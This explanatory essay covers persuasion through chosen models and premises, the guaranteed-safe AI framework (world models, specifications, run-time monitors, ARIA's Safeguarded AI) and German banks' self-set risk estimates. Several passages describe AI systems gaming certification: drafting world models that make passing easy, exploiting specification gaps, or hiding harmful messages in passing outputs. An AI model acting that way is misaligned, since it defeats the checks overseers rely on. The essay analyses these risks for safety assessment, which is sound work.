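Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the robot is safe, and their default model gave the test results a probability of 0.6. The vendor can raise the assessor's belief that the robot is safe to at most 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. It reaches that limit with a model in which a safe robot was certain to produce these results and an unsafe one had a 3/7 chance, because this model also gives the results a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

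If the default gives the results a probability of only 0.2, the formula yields 1.5, which sets no limit. The vendor can then propose a model in which only a safe robot could have produced the results. This model gives the results a probability of 0.3, higher than the default's 0.2, and an assessor who adopts it becomes certain that the robot is safe.

Assessors are therefore easiest to mislead when the results puzzle them. A long record can make this worse, because the longer the record, the less probable its exact sequence of results. If a robot passes each test with probability 1/2, any particular sequence of 20 results has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that more data limit a persuader only if the receiver accepts a single interpretation of them.

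The limit also assumes that the receiver is willing to consider every model. An investor who considers only models with a change at some point ends up at 80%, but one who considers every model can end up at 99%. An assessor can therefore protect themselves by asking for a reason that doesn't come from the test results, such as a dated release note showing what the software update changed.

### Why the true model can lose

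The investor in the example already had the true model and gave it up. This happens most easily when chance plays a large part, because the true model then gives any particular record a low probability, while a false model can give it a higher one by fitting chance events as if they were a pattern.

An honest expert might even protect the investor better by proposing a false model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that one such model leads the investor to the same belief as the true one but fits the record 29 times better. If the expert proposes it, a persuader can raise the investor's estimate to only 76%, instead of 99%. Assessors should not want experts to argue this way, but a critic who admits that some results were luck will sound less convincing than a vendor who can explain them all.

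Competition between persuaders doesn't solve the problem, although in disclosure theory it often brings out the truth. Suppose one persuader wants the investor to be optimistic, another wants the investor to be pessimistic, and the investor will consider any model. Either persuader can propose that the record was inevitable however good the entrepreneur is. No model fits better, so whichever side would otherwise lose has a reason to propose it. Under that model the record carries no information about the entrepreneur, and the investor returns to the prior estimate of 50%. An assessor who listens to experts for the vendor and for a rival may likewise end up ignoring informative tests.

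Requiring the persuader to give everyone the same model can help. Pat thinks there is a 20% chance that an investment fund is good, and Oscar thinks 40%. Each will buy if their belief reaches 50%. The fund had high returns last year. Pat's default model gave that a probability of 35%, and Oscar's gave it 64%. A broker who talks to them separately can raise Pat's belief to 57% and Oscar's to 62.5%. But any model that persuades Oscar has to imply that high returns are fairly common in bad funds too, which leaves Pat's belief at 38% at most. Regulators could therefore require a vendor to publish one model for all its assessors and customers.

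### An experiment with financial advice

In the theory, receivers naively ignore that the persuader chose the model after seeing the data. Real people differ in how they use competing models. In an earlier experiment by Aina and Schneider, many participants relied only on the best-fitting model, but *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports that weighting the models by Bayes' rule was the most common behaviour. Weighting gives limited protection, since an investor who starts with equal trust in the two models of the entrepreneur ends up at 76%, close to the persuader's 80%.

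Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with online participants who played advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company, which had changed its chief executive once. The investor estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent the investor a "narrative" of three numbers: the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

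Only the chance of success after the change affected anyone's pay, but advisers also adjusted the year of the change and the chance before it to make their claims fit the data. In one illustration, the true chance is 66% until year 6 and 50% afterwards. An adviser who wants a high estimate can claim that the change came in year 3, with a 33% chance before it and a 72% chance after it.

*Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), the registration of a follow-up experiment, reports that investors' estimates moved 4.8 percentage points in the direction their advisers wanted, even when the investors knew that the adviser had no extra information. In another version, investors chose between a human adviser's narrative and a computer's. They were 7.8 points less likely to choose the human's when the computer's narrative fitted the data well than when it fitted poorly, although the computer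 made the same claim about the current chief executive in both cases.

In one round the computer sent the true process, but 49% of investors chose the human's narrative. Random choice would have given about the same result, and a third of the human advisers were trying to be accurate. The figure therefore suggests that investors couldn't recognise the truth, not that they preferred a false story.

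Barron and Fries also tried three protections, in versions where the advisers knew the true process. When advisers had a reason to mislead, investors' estimates were wrong by 15.3 points on average without protection. The table shows how each protection changed that error, in percentage points:

| Protection | All such advisers | Those who told the truth | Those who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors learn what their adviser is paid for | −0.7 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
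| Investors write down their own model first | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Advisers can't see the company's record | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

None of the changes in the first column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Learning about the adviser's pay made investors more sceptical. This helped against lies, but about 30% of these advisers' narratives were true, and investors distrusted those too.

The last row is discouraging if you hope to catch a prover with data the prover hasn't seen. But these advisers knew the true process, so they could guess roughly what the record looked like. The investors also had only ten results to compare with the narrative, whereas an assessor can collect more data and calculate the fit.

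### Leaving out variables

A persuader who can choose which variables to reveal may mislead even a receiver with unlimited data. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study a receiver who sees the exact statistical relationships between the revealed variables. This receiver accepts a causal claim only if those relationships rule out every rival explanation that uses the same variables.

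In their example, people with an MBA earn more only because ability and social skills lead to both an MBA and high pay. A business school tells an employee about one more variable, work experience, which raises pay but is unrelated to having an MBA. Among people with the same pay, the two are correlated, because those with less experience tend to have more ability or social skills, which also make an MBA more likely. If high pay led people to take an MBA, experience and MBAs would be correlated in the whole population too, and they aren't. The only remaining explanation that uses just these three variables is that an MBA raises pay, which is false.

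An employer who wants to correct the mistake has to reveal every common cause, which is harder. Revealing ability alone isn't enough, because MBAs and pay are still correlated among people of equal ability. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that revealing one or two well-chosen variables is often enough to convince the receiver of a causal link, but dispelling that belief requires revealing all the common causes. However, this receiver never comes to believe that causation runs opposite to its true direction.

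The employee assumes that no hidden variable affects both who gets an MBA and how much they earn. An assessor should add the equivalent premise to the list for any causal claim. For example, a vendor may show that robots with its new software hit fewer people, but the hospitals that install updates promptly may also have wider corridors. Installing the software on a random half of the robots would remove this problem, and no one would need to identify the common causes.

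### Finding a persuasive model and checking one

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) asks how much computation persuasion takes. A persuader has a list of facts and wants the receiver's belief in a claim to reach a certain threshold. The persuader may report any selection of the facts or, equivalently, propose a model in which only those facts matter. Checking whether a selection works is easy, since it only requires computing two probabilities and dividing one by the other. Finding a selection that works is NP-hard, because each fact can change the significance of the others. Since solutions are also quick to check, the problem is NP-complete.

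The published proof contains a mistake. It assumes that if no element is common to all the sets in a group, then no two of them overlap. It also uses only the case in which the receiver must become certain, which is easy to solve. But the theorem holds for any threshold below certainty. One proof starts from the NP-hard problem of choosing at most k committees that together include everyone in an organisation. Each person becomes a case in which the claim is false. Each committee becomes a fact that rules out its members' cases and one further case, in which the claim is true. The proof also adds a case in which the claim is false and which no fact rules out. The persuader must eliminate every member's case with few facts, because each fact also removes some support for the claim. With suitable probabilities, the receiver's belief reaches the threshold exactly when k committees are enough.

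The result suggests that an assessor may find a vendor's selection convincing but be unable to find the selection that would support the opposite conclusion. The quick check covers only the reported facts, so it can't reveal how the omitted ones would have affected the conclusion. An AI prover with plenty of computing power can try far more selections than people can.

The theorem doesn't show how large this advantage is, because it concerns the hardest cases as the list of facts grows. In such cases extra computing power may help very little. If the only method is to try every selection, each further fact doubles the work, so a prover with a thousand times the computing power can handle only about ten more facts. Short lists are easy for everyone, since 20 facts allow about a million selections, which a laptop can try. Some long lists are easy too. In Wojtowicz's example, a persuader who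 wants an average to look high can just report the highest measurements.

### Tests that are harder to select for

The assessor can record the vendor's model, with a date, before running new tests, because the vendor can't fit its model to results that don't exist yet. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply a similar test to *Good to Great*, Jim Collins's 2001 management book. Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had greatly outperformed the market for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. On the data up to then, a model in which the companies really had changed at the start of those 15 years fitted 8 times better than one in which they were just lucky. Over nearly 20 further years, the companies did slightly worse than average. With those years included, the change model fits 25% worse than the luck model.

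The assessor should judge the models on the new tests alone. Suppose the robot that failed two tests and then passed three takes ten more and passes six. If each model uses the first five tests to predict the next ten, the model without a change gives the new results 1.9 times the probability that the vendor's model does. But if the assessor pools all 15 tests, the vendor's model still fits 2.7 times better, because its better fit to the first five outweighs its worse predictions of the next ten.

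The vendor also must not revise its model and then count the same tests as support for the new version. When critics pointed out that some of the companies had failed, Collins replied that the reasons for a winning streak are still worth studying after it ends. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest reading this reply as a new model, in which the companies became great and later declined. If the vendor likewise attributes the four new failures to a second software fault, the revised model needs new tests.

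New tests in the vendor's own test hall reveal little about hospital corridors. The assessor should choose the test conditions and not announce them until the vendor has finalized its model. Preferably, the assessor should draw floors, loads and times of day at random from those the customer expects, and add a few rare ones.

The assessor should also look at the other models that fit. In the example of the first five tests, the change could have come after any of the first four, and the vendor picked the place that fitted best. A model with the change there fits 5 times better than one with no change, but the average over all four places is only 2.3 times better. An assessor who puts half the initial weight on no change and splits the rest equally among the four places should give the robot a 70% chance of passing its next test, not 80%.

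Nobody can list every model that fits a long test log, but the assessor can ask a second AI prover to find one that fits as well as the vendor's and in which the robot hits someone. Suppose the vendor has tested its brakes only at speeds up to 2 m/s. Its model, in which the robot brakes at 4 m/s² at every speed, fits those tests exactly as well as one in which hot brake pads reduce this to 3 m/s² above 2 m/s. If the robot is travelling at 3 m/s, the first model gives a braking distance of 1.13 m and the second gives 1.33 m. A few test stops from 3 m/s would distinguish between the two models.

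## Who chooses the world model in guaranteed-safe AI

The robot vendor only has to model brakes, floors and people on foot. A safety proof for an AI system that runs a power grid or designs drugs needs a model of much more of the world, and somebody has to write it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a framework for such proofs with three parts:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
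2. A safety specification, which states formally which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A checking program, which certifies that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The AI system submits its output, such as a plan or a program, and the output takes effect only if it passes the check.

The world model allows the certificate to cover outcomes. Without one, a checking program could verify that the robot sends a braking command whenever its sensor reports a person, but not that the robot stops in time. The certificate may be a proof that harm never happens, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade these guarantees from 0, for none, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read, but even that proof is conditional on the world model.

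"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that society should ideally set the specification's risk limits by collective deliberation. Its definition does not specify who should write the world model. But it says developers should have to show that dangerous systems are safe, so in practice a developer would probably write the model or pay for it.

### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last two columns of this table add who would write the model and what an interested party could gain by changing it, which the grades leave out.

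| Level | World model | Who writes it | What an interested party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain the assumptions | The developer, without stating them | Avoid ever having to defend a premise |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A training process that the developer runs | Retrain the simulator until the system passes |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test against models by human scientists | A learning system | Choose favourable training data and test models |
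| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Experts, AI systems or both | Choose lenient auditors, or give them too much to read |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Engineers or AI systems | Choose which objects and situations to include |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | Weaken the specification |

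A vendor can abuse Level 4 without changing the laws of physics, because those laws do not determine what is on a hospital floor. A physicist can derive the robot's braking from the friction between tyre and floor, but somebody has to supply the friction value, and the vendor may supply the value for a dry floor.

At Level 5, a claim must be proved for every possible world, so there is no model to abuse. This suits few claims about physical machines. The robot, for example, won't stop in time in worlds where the floor is ice.

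One system can combine world models of several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest very rigorous models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour. A vendor could therefore advertise a level 4 model of its motors while a level 1 simulator predicts how people walk. The guarantee depends on both, so an assessor should ask for the level of each model.

### Grades of specification

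The specifications have eight levels:

| Level | Specification | Who can change it | What that party could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody | The developer has nothing to violate |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system | Whoever recruits the judges | Lenient ratings |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an AI system interprets | The author and the interpreter's trainer | A lenient reading of a strict text |
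| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | The engineers who write them | Freedom to omit awkward properties |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks that recognise concepts such as "person" | The engineers and the networks' trainers | A convenient meaning for a key word |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and humans audit | The AI systems' operators and the auditors | Parts that look strict but leave gaps when combined |
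| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A large group of specialists | Exceptions that few outsiders would notice |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in every context | Whoever decides what humans want | Power over everyone else |

At levels 2 and 4, a developer can change the specification without editing its text. Suppose the rule is that the robot must never touch a person, and the specification uses a neural network to identify people. If the network doesn't recognise someone in a wheelchair as a person, the robot can hit them and still satisfy the rule. Retraining the network changes the meaning of the rule, so an assessor should treat each version of the network as a new specification.

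### The developer, the drafting AI and the certified system

The developer has the most obvious interest, because it can't sell the system without the certificate. It can search for a favourable world model, just as the robot vendor searched for favourable premises.

An AI system may also draft the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this where the world is too complicated for engineers to model by hand, and suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program. Even if the drafting AI has no stake in sales, its training can create a similar bias. If training rewards it whenever the system passes certification, it will learn to write world models that make passing easy, just as AI provers learn to exploit weak specifications. If training rewards it for predicting ordinary data, it may neglect rare events, which matter most for safety. An assessor should ask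 what score the developer used to train the drafting AI. A safer score would reward it for finding real behaviour that the current world model excludes.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the AI that searches for proofs should learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so that it knows little about the outside world and has little opportunity to affect it. This precaution can't work for an AI that drafts world models, because that AI has to know about the world.

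The worst arrangement is for the certified system to write its own world model, because its plans and its model may then have the same errors. A system that has never learned about wheelchairs would leave them out of the model and also fail to avoid them. A system with harmful aims could deliberately leave a gap in the model and then exploit it.

Even if someone else writes the world model, the certified system chooses which output to submit. If it searches thousands of plans for the one that scores best in the model, it will tend to find plans that benefit from the model's errors. It might also hide a harmful message or effect in an output that passes. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, proposes requiring a proof that the submitted solution is the only correct one. The system could then either submit that solution or decline,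 which gives it at most one bit of influence. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. Neither rule corrects errors in the world model, so the only solution that is correct according to the model may still be harmful in reality.

### Models that allow more than reality does

The main technical answer to doubtful premises is overapproximation, which means using a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The model doesn't have to predict what will happen. Ammann's example is a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees, which can be accurate without giving the exact temperature.

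The vendor's first proof already used this method, because its premises were limits such as "never faster than 1.5 m/s". The original robot travels up to 0.7 m and takes up to 0.6 s to stop, and it detects people at 2 m. These are some of the ways to model an approaching person:

| Approach speeds the model allows | Most the gap can close | Does the proof work? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.2 m/s | 1.42 m | Yes |
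| Anything up to 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | Yes |
| Anything up to 2 m/s | 1.9 m | Yes |
| Anything up to 3 m/s | 2.5 m | No |
| Any speed at all | No limit | No |

A model in which everyone walks at exactly 1.2 m/s is false in almost every corridor, so the proof based on it covers almost nobody. The model with speeds up to 2 m/s covers people who stroll, hurry, or speed up halfway, as long as they stay within the limit. The proof based on this second model shows that the robot stops in time in every case the model allows, so the guarantee applies to these people even if the model also allows cases that never happen.

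This reasoning applies only to claims about every case. If the vendor proves that the robot can reach the ward in at least one case the model allows, that case may never happen.

A model can also be too wide. The last model in the table is certainly true of human walking speeds, but it allows a person to cross 2 m before the robot can react. It can't support a proof for any robot that moves, even in a hospital where nobody runs. The vendor therefore has to choose a limit below the threshold of 2.17 m/s, and the assessor has to decide whether real people stay below it.

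The claim that the model covers reality is also a premise. Engineers can prove that a simple model covers a more detailed one, for example by showing that the assumed braking figure is below every figure a friction model predicts. The friction model then has to cover the real floor. Each such proof replaces one model with another, and the last model needs support from measurements. Measuring any number of slow walkers can't prove that people always stay within the model's 2 m/s limit, since one child running at 3 m/s would disprove it.

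Overapproximation therefore changes which premise the vendor has to choose, but the vendor still chooses it. The vendor wants a model just narrow enough for the proof to work, while a careful assessor wants it wide enough to cover unexpected behaviour. The method still helps, because a limit on how fast people walk is much easier to defend than a prediction of how fast each person will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour in particular. Their world model may include a class of possible behaviours for each human, and the system must be safe for all of them.

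### Sets of probabilities

Some hazards are too common to exclude and too rare to assume in every case. To handle these, Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to return a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes, given a state of the world and an action. A model that returns only one distribution is an ordinary probabilistic model, and one that returns every possible distribution supports no useful conclusions.

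Suppose the vendor thinks that between 0.1% and 0.5% of encounters involve someone moving faster than 2.17 m/s, but does not know how the share varies between wards. A model with a single probability of 0.1% and independent encounters gives a 9.5% chance of at least one such encounter in 100. If the model allows any probability in the range, a guarantee has to hold for the highest, 0.5%, and the chance rises to 39%. If the model also allows the encounters to depend on one another, the chance can be as high as 50%.

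The wider set more accurately reflects what the vendor knows. But the vendor chose the range, and if the true share is 0.8%, all these figures are too low.

### Short periods of certification

A certificate can also cover a limited period, after which the system has to pass again or move to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, and the proof covers n steps, the system is safe throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Limiting the period is attractive because this bound falls as n grows. The formula assumes that the limit of ε applies at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps.

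If the robot makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.4% for ten minutes, 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. The vendor can't improve the figure for the day just by issuing 144 ten-minute certificates, because 0.994 to the power of 144 is about 42%. The short period helps only if someone uses each renewal to compare the model with new observations and correct it.

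Short periods also make the proof easier. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one that nobody fully trusts and a simple backup. The checking program only has to prove that after the next step or two the backup could still take over and keep the system safe, not that the advanced controller is safe forever.

For the robot, the backup can be a controller that brakes. At 2 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 1.6 m to stop in time. In a tenth of a second, the robot and a person can close the gap by 0.35 m. The advanced controller may therefore stay in control for another tenth of a second if the gap is at least 1.95 m. Otherwise, the backup brakes. This requires predicting what the person will do over only the next 0.7 s, rather than the next minute.

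The backup works because the robot can stop. An AI system that designs a virus or publishes instructions for making one can't undo what it did, and the harm may appear months after every certificate has expired. The backup also relies on its own premises, including the vendor's braking figure.

### Monitors that switch to a backup

A run-time monitor compares the world model with what happens as the system runs, and switches to a backup if an observation contradicts the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that turning a system off can be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup needs its own specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

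A monitor could measure the robot's braking at every routine stop and limit the robot to 1 m/s if it records less than 3.5 m/s². The proof needs at least 3.03 m/s² at 2 m/s but only about 1.15 m/s² at 1 m/s, so it would still hold at the lower speed with badly worn brakes. The vendor would then have replaced a doubtful premise with a much weaker one before anyone was in danger.

The monitor can fail by warning too late, as when the robot first meets a soapy patch at the moment a person appears. It can also fail by giving no warning at all. If the sensor misses someone, the monitor receives no observation that contradicts the model until the robot hits them.

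The vendor also has an interest in how the monitor is set. Every switch to 1 m/s delays deliveries, so the vendor gains by lowering the alarm limit from 3.5 to 3.1 m/s² or by monitoring only the parts that rarely fail. An assessor should list the alarm limits and the measured quantities among the premises.

Monitors can compensate for models whose accuracy is unproven. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified a limit on its error. A monitor could have compared the ball's real path with the simulated one and switched to a more cautious controller when the two differed.

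When a safety proof depends on a world model, a monitor tests whether the model still holds, so monitoring is consistent with trusting the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the framework, approves of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but that is true only if the guarantee is unconditional.

### The dispute over feasibility

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs would not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Ammann's reply quotes several of Dickson's points. Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, so any guarantee would concern a simplified model and not the world. For example, engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander but did not prove that the lander would land or that its transistors would work. He also argued that a useful model would need detailed data about the starting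 state of everything relevant, including human bodies and brains.

The last point is too strong. As Ammann replies, a model needs complete starting data only if it has to make exact predictions. The robot's proof applies wherever a person is, as long as they are at least 2 m away when the robot detects them.

Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the framework, replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that a proof doesn't need to simulate those events step by step. For example, the total energy of a weight on a frictionless spring stays constant, so if someone pulls the weight 10 cm from its resting point and lets go, it will never move further away than that. Omohundro also stressed that nobody has to verify arbitrary machines, because engineers can design new ones that are easy to verify.

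This is a good answer for machines, because a vendor can choose brakes that are easy to model. But the vendor can't redesign the people in the corridor, and knowing the laws that govern particles doesn't give it a limit on how fast people walk. The spring example also depends on a premise that nobody pushes the weight again.

Dickson expected AI to help with proving much sooner than with modelling. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean-checked version, and Anthropic announced Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries. Proving is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was when Dickson wrote. Neither result required a model of people or living cells, so his doubts about modelling remain.

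Despite the title of the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, wants formal verification to be one method among several. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the guaranteed-safe AI framework has not solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on the threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why.

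Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it is unrealistic to expect overapproximations that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. The hardest case is DNA synthesis machines, which Max Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

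Ammann answers with an overapproximation, a model that allows for more than can actually happen. To show that a virus can't infect humans, one would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, because a model this broad usually rules out some acceptable things too.

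The proposal is far more modest than simulating a human being, but it assumes that a virus can enter a cell only through an interaction between one viral protein and one surface protein, and that biologists can predict all such interactions. It also covers only infection, and DNA can do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it into cells with gene-editing tools. Ammann acknowledges that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. So Hatfield-Dodds is right that nobody has shown a useful overapproximation for this case, but the example does not show that one is impossible.

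The case is weaker for human psychology. If the model allows people to react to a message in any way, the checking program would reject almost every message as potentially harmful. If it allows only some reactions, somebody has to know which ones to exclude. Ammann accepts that the framework is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open, and recommends it for fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains.

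Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss whether the method is feasible in such closed fields, but argue that it is necessary for AI in general. Hatfield-Dodds admits that different people often make the two arguments, but the effect is similar to that of Pfleiderer's chameleon models. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the method is feasible in the field where the vendor wants to use the proof.

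Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof needs a model that covers every path to harm, while a dangerous system needs one that is accurate along only a single path. The system's model may also be a neural network that nobody can read.

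### How far explicit premises help

The framework's defenders reply to all these objections that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false. Testing, for example, assumes that the test cases resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model makes such assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them, as they can in other safety-critical industries. Ammann adds that it is not clear that this approach needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than others do.

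The reply is right that a false assumption is no reason to prefer a method that hides it. If the vendor has written "nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s", an assessor can check this in the corridor with a speed gun. The assessor may never discover the same assumption if it is implicit in a million hours of training data.

Making premises explicit helps less when an interested party wrote them, because a published world model doesn't show which alternatives the vendor tried. If the model is a neural network, publishing its weights makes it explicit only in the sense that everyone can look at the same numbers.

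The framework offers one protection that an ordinary proof lacks. The world model is separate from the AI system, so an assessor can replace the model and run the check again. They could test the vendor's robot against a rival's model of hospital corridors, or against the vendor's model from two years ago. If the robot passes only with the vendor's latest model, the assessor should find out what changed. Using an existing model takes much less work than writing one from scratch, but the vendor must supply a version of the system that the assessor can run.

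Replacing the model helps less if every available model comes from the same source. Developers might share a model to save money, and Dalrymple and colleagues count such savings as an advantage of the framework. A shared model is harder to tailor to one product, but an error in it would affect every system that uses it, and the developers who share it might all prefer the same favourable assumption.

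### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas so far may be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the programme and Ammann now directs it. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

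In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* says that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep dangerous AI from becoming openly available. If such AI is openly available, people can run it without a gatekeeper.

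The change makes world models easier to write, although ARIA did not give this as a reason for it. A program's surroundings are largely other programs and hardware, which engineers designed and can describe exactly. A physical field can take much more work. ARIA reports that the team on an earlier project, about pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of their processes. Such people know the work better than outsiders do, but some may also gain from a favourable model.

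In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. The programme therefore plans tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and tools that record who made each choice. It also plans run-time monitors. These tools would help an assessor find omissions, but they will themselves use AI, so the assessor should not let the vendor choose or configure them.

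For scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, Ammann expects that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. This is sensible when nobody knows the true causes, but a consistent model can still be false, so an assessor should not accept a certificate of consistency as a certificate of correctness.

The thesis also discusses how a proof can pass from one organisation to another. Dickson had also objected that a regulator who receives a vendor's proof needs to know that it describes the system on sale. Ammann had suggested in an earlier reply that cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could tie the proof to the system, but the assessor then has to trust the hardware as well.

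Vendors may also want to keep their designs secret. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a program meets a specification without revealing the program. Such a proof is acceptable to an assessor only if the specification and the world model remain public. If the vendor hides those too, the assessor learns that the conclusion follows from some premises but can't judge whether those premises are believable.

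ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, puts several of these ideas into practice. It admits that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and trusted components may fail. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software and one "red team" to attack it. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for review.

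A blue team chooses its own premises by declaring its specification and threat model. But ARIA approves each target and judges whether the threat model is realistic and the remaining assumptions are clear. The red team must come from a different organisation and can watch the blue teams at work. The teams must also publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA pays both sides and wants the programme to succeed, so it is not a neutral judge, but publication lets outsiders check its judgement.

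The call also shows how much a threat model can leave out. ARIA argues that defenders can win in "pure cyber", where attackers only send data to a system, because the possible attacks are limited and engineers can in principle describe them all. The category excludes deceiving employees, wrong settings, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

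One suggested target is the software that decides which devices may join a private network built with WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections. The proof would assume that the encryption works and that the system for issuing identities can be trusted. It would therefore not cover an attacker who deceives the people issuing identities into granting a genuine one.

The first teams were due to start in September 2026, which would put the first red-team attacks in October. By August, ARIA was inviting further applications at any time on its *Safeguarded AI* page, with reviews every quarter. When a red team breaks a verified system, its report should show which premise failed and whether the blue team had listed it. Assessors should then test that kind of premise harder if it was listed, or conclude that the published assumptions were incomplete if it was not.

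## Deciding who sets the premises, and when

ARIA lets each blue team declare its own threat model and then decides whether to accept it. Bank and aircraft regulators have long worked in a similar way, and researchers and accident investigators have since compared some of the assumptions those regulators accepted with what happened.

### German banks and their own risk models

Banks have to finance part of their lending with their own capital to absorb losses when borrowers default. Under the older rules, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and required the same share of capital for every loan in a category. The Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. A bank needed less capital for a loan if it estimated a lower probability of default.

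Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates with loan records from the German central bank. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, and only once they were comfortable with each model's reliability, so for several years a bank could have some loans under the new rules and others still under the old ones. Some firms also borrowed from two such banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but the estimate affected the capital requirement of only one of them.

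For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. If a bank whose capital didn't depend on the estimate put the chance of default at 0.5%, a bank whose capital did would typically have reported between 0.36% and 0.39%. The estimates were also lower than actual default rates, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points according to a 2016 version of the study by Behn and colleagues. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed 34.7 billion euros of capital for these loans on top of about 46 billion.

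The new approach was expensive to set up, so only the largest banks adopted it. They then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the old rules. The study does not weigh the benefits of this extra lending against the reduced protection against losses.

Surprise at the 2008 financial crisis does not explain the gap well. The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans under the old rules were not too low in the same way. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

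Another possibility is that the portfolios supervisors approved first differed from the rest. Comparing loans to the same firm removes much of this difference. When Behn and colleagues looked only at loans under the new rules, they also found the largest underestimates where banks had most to gain, such as at banks short of capital.

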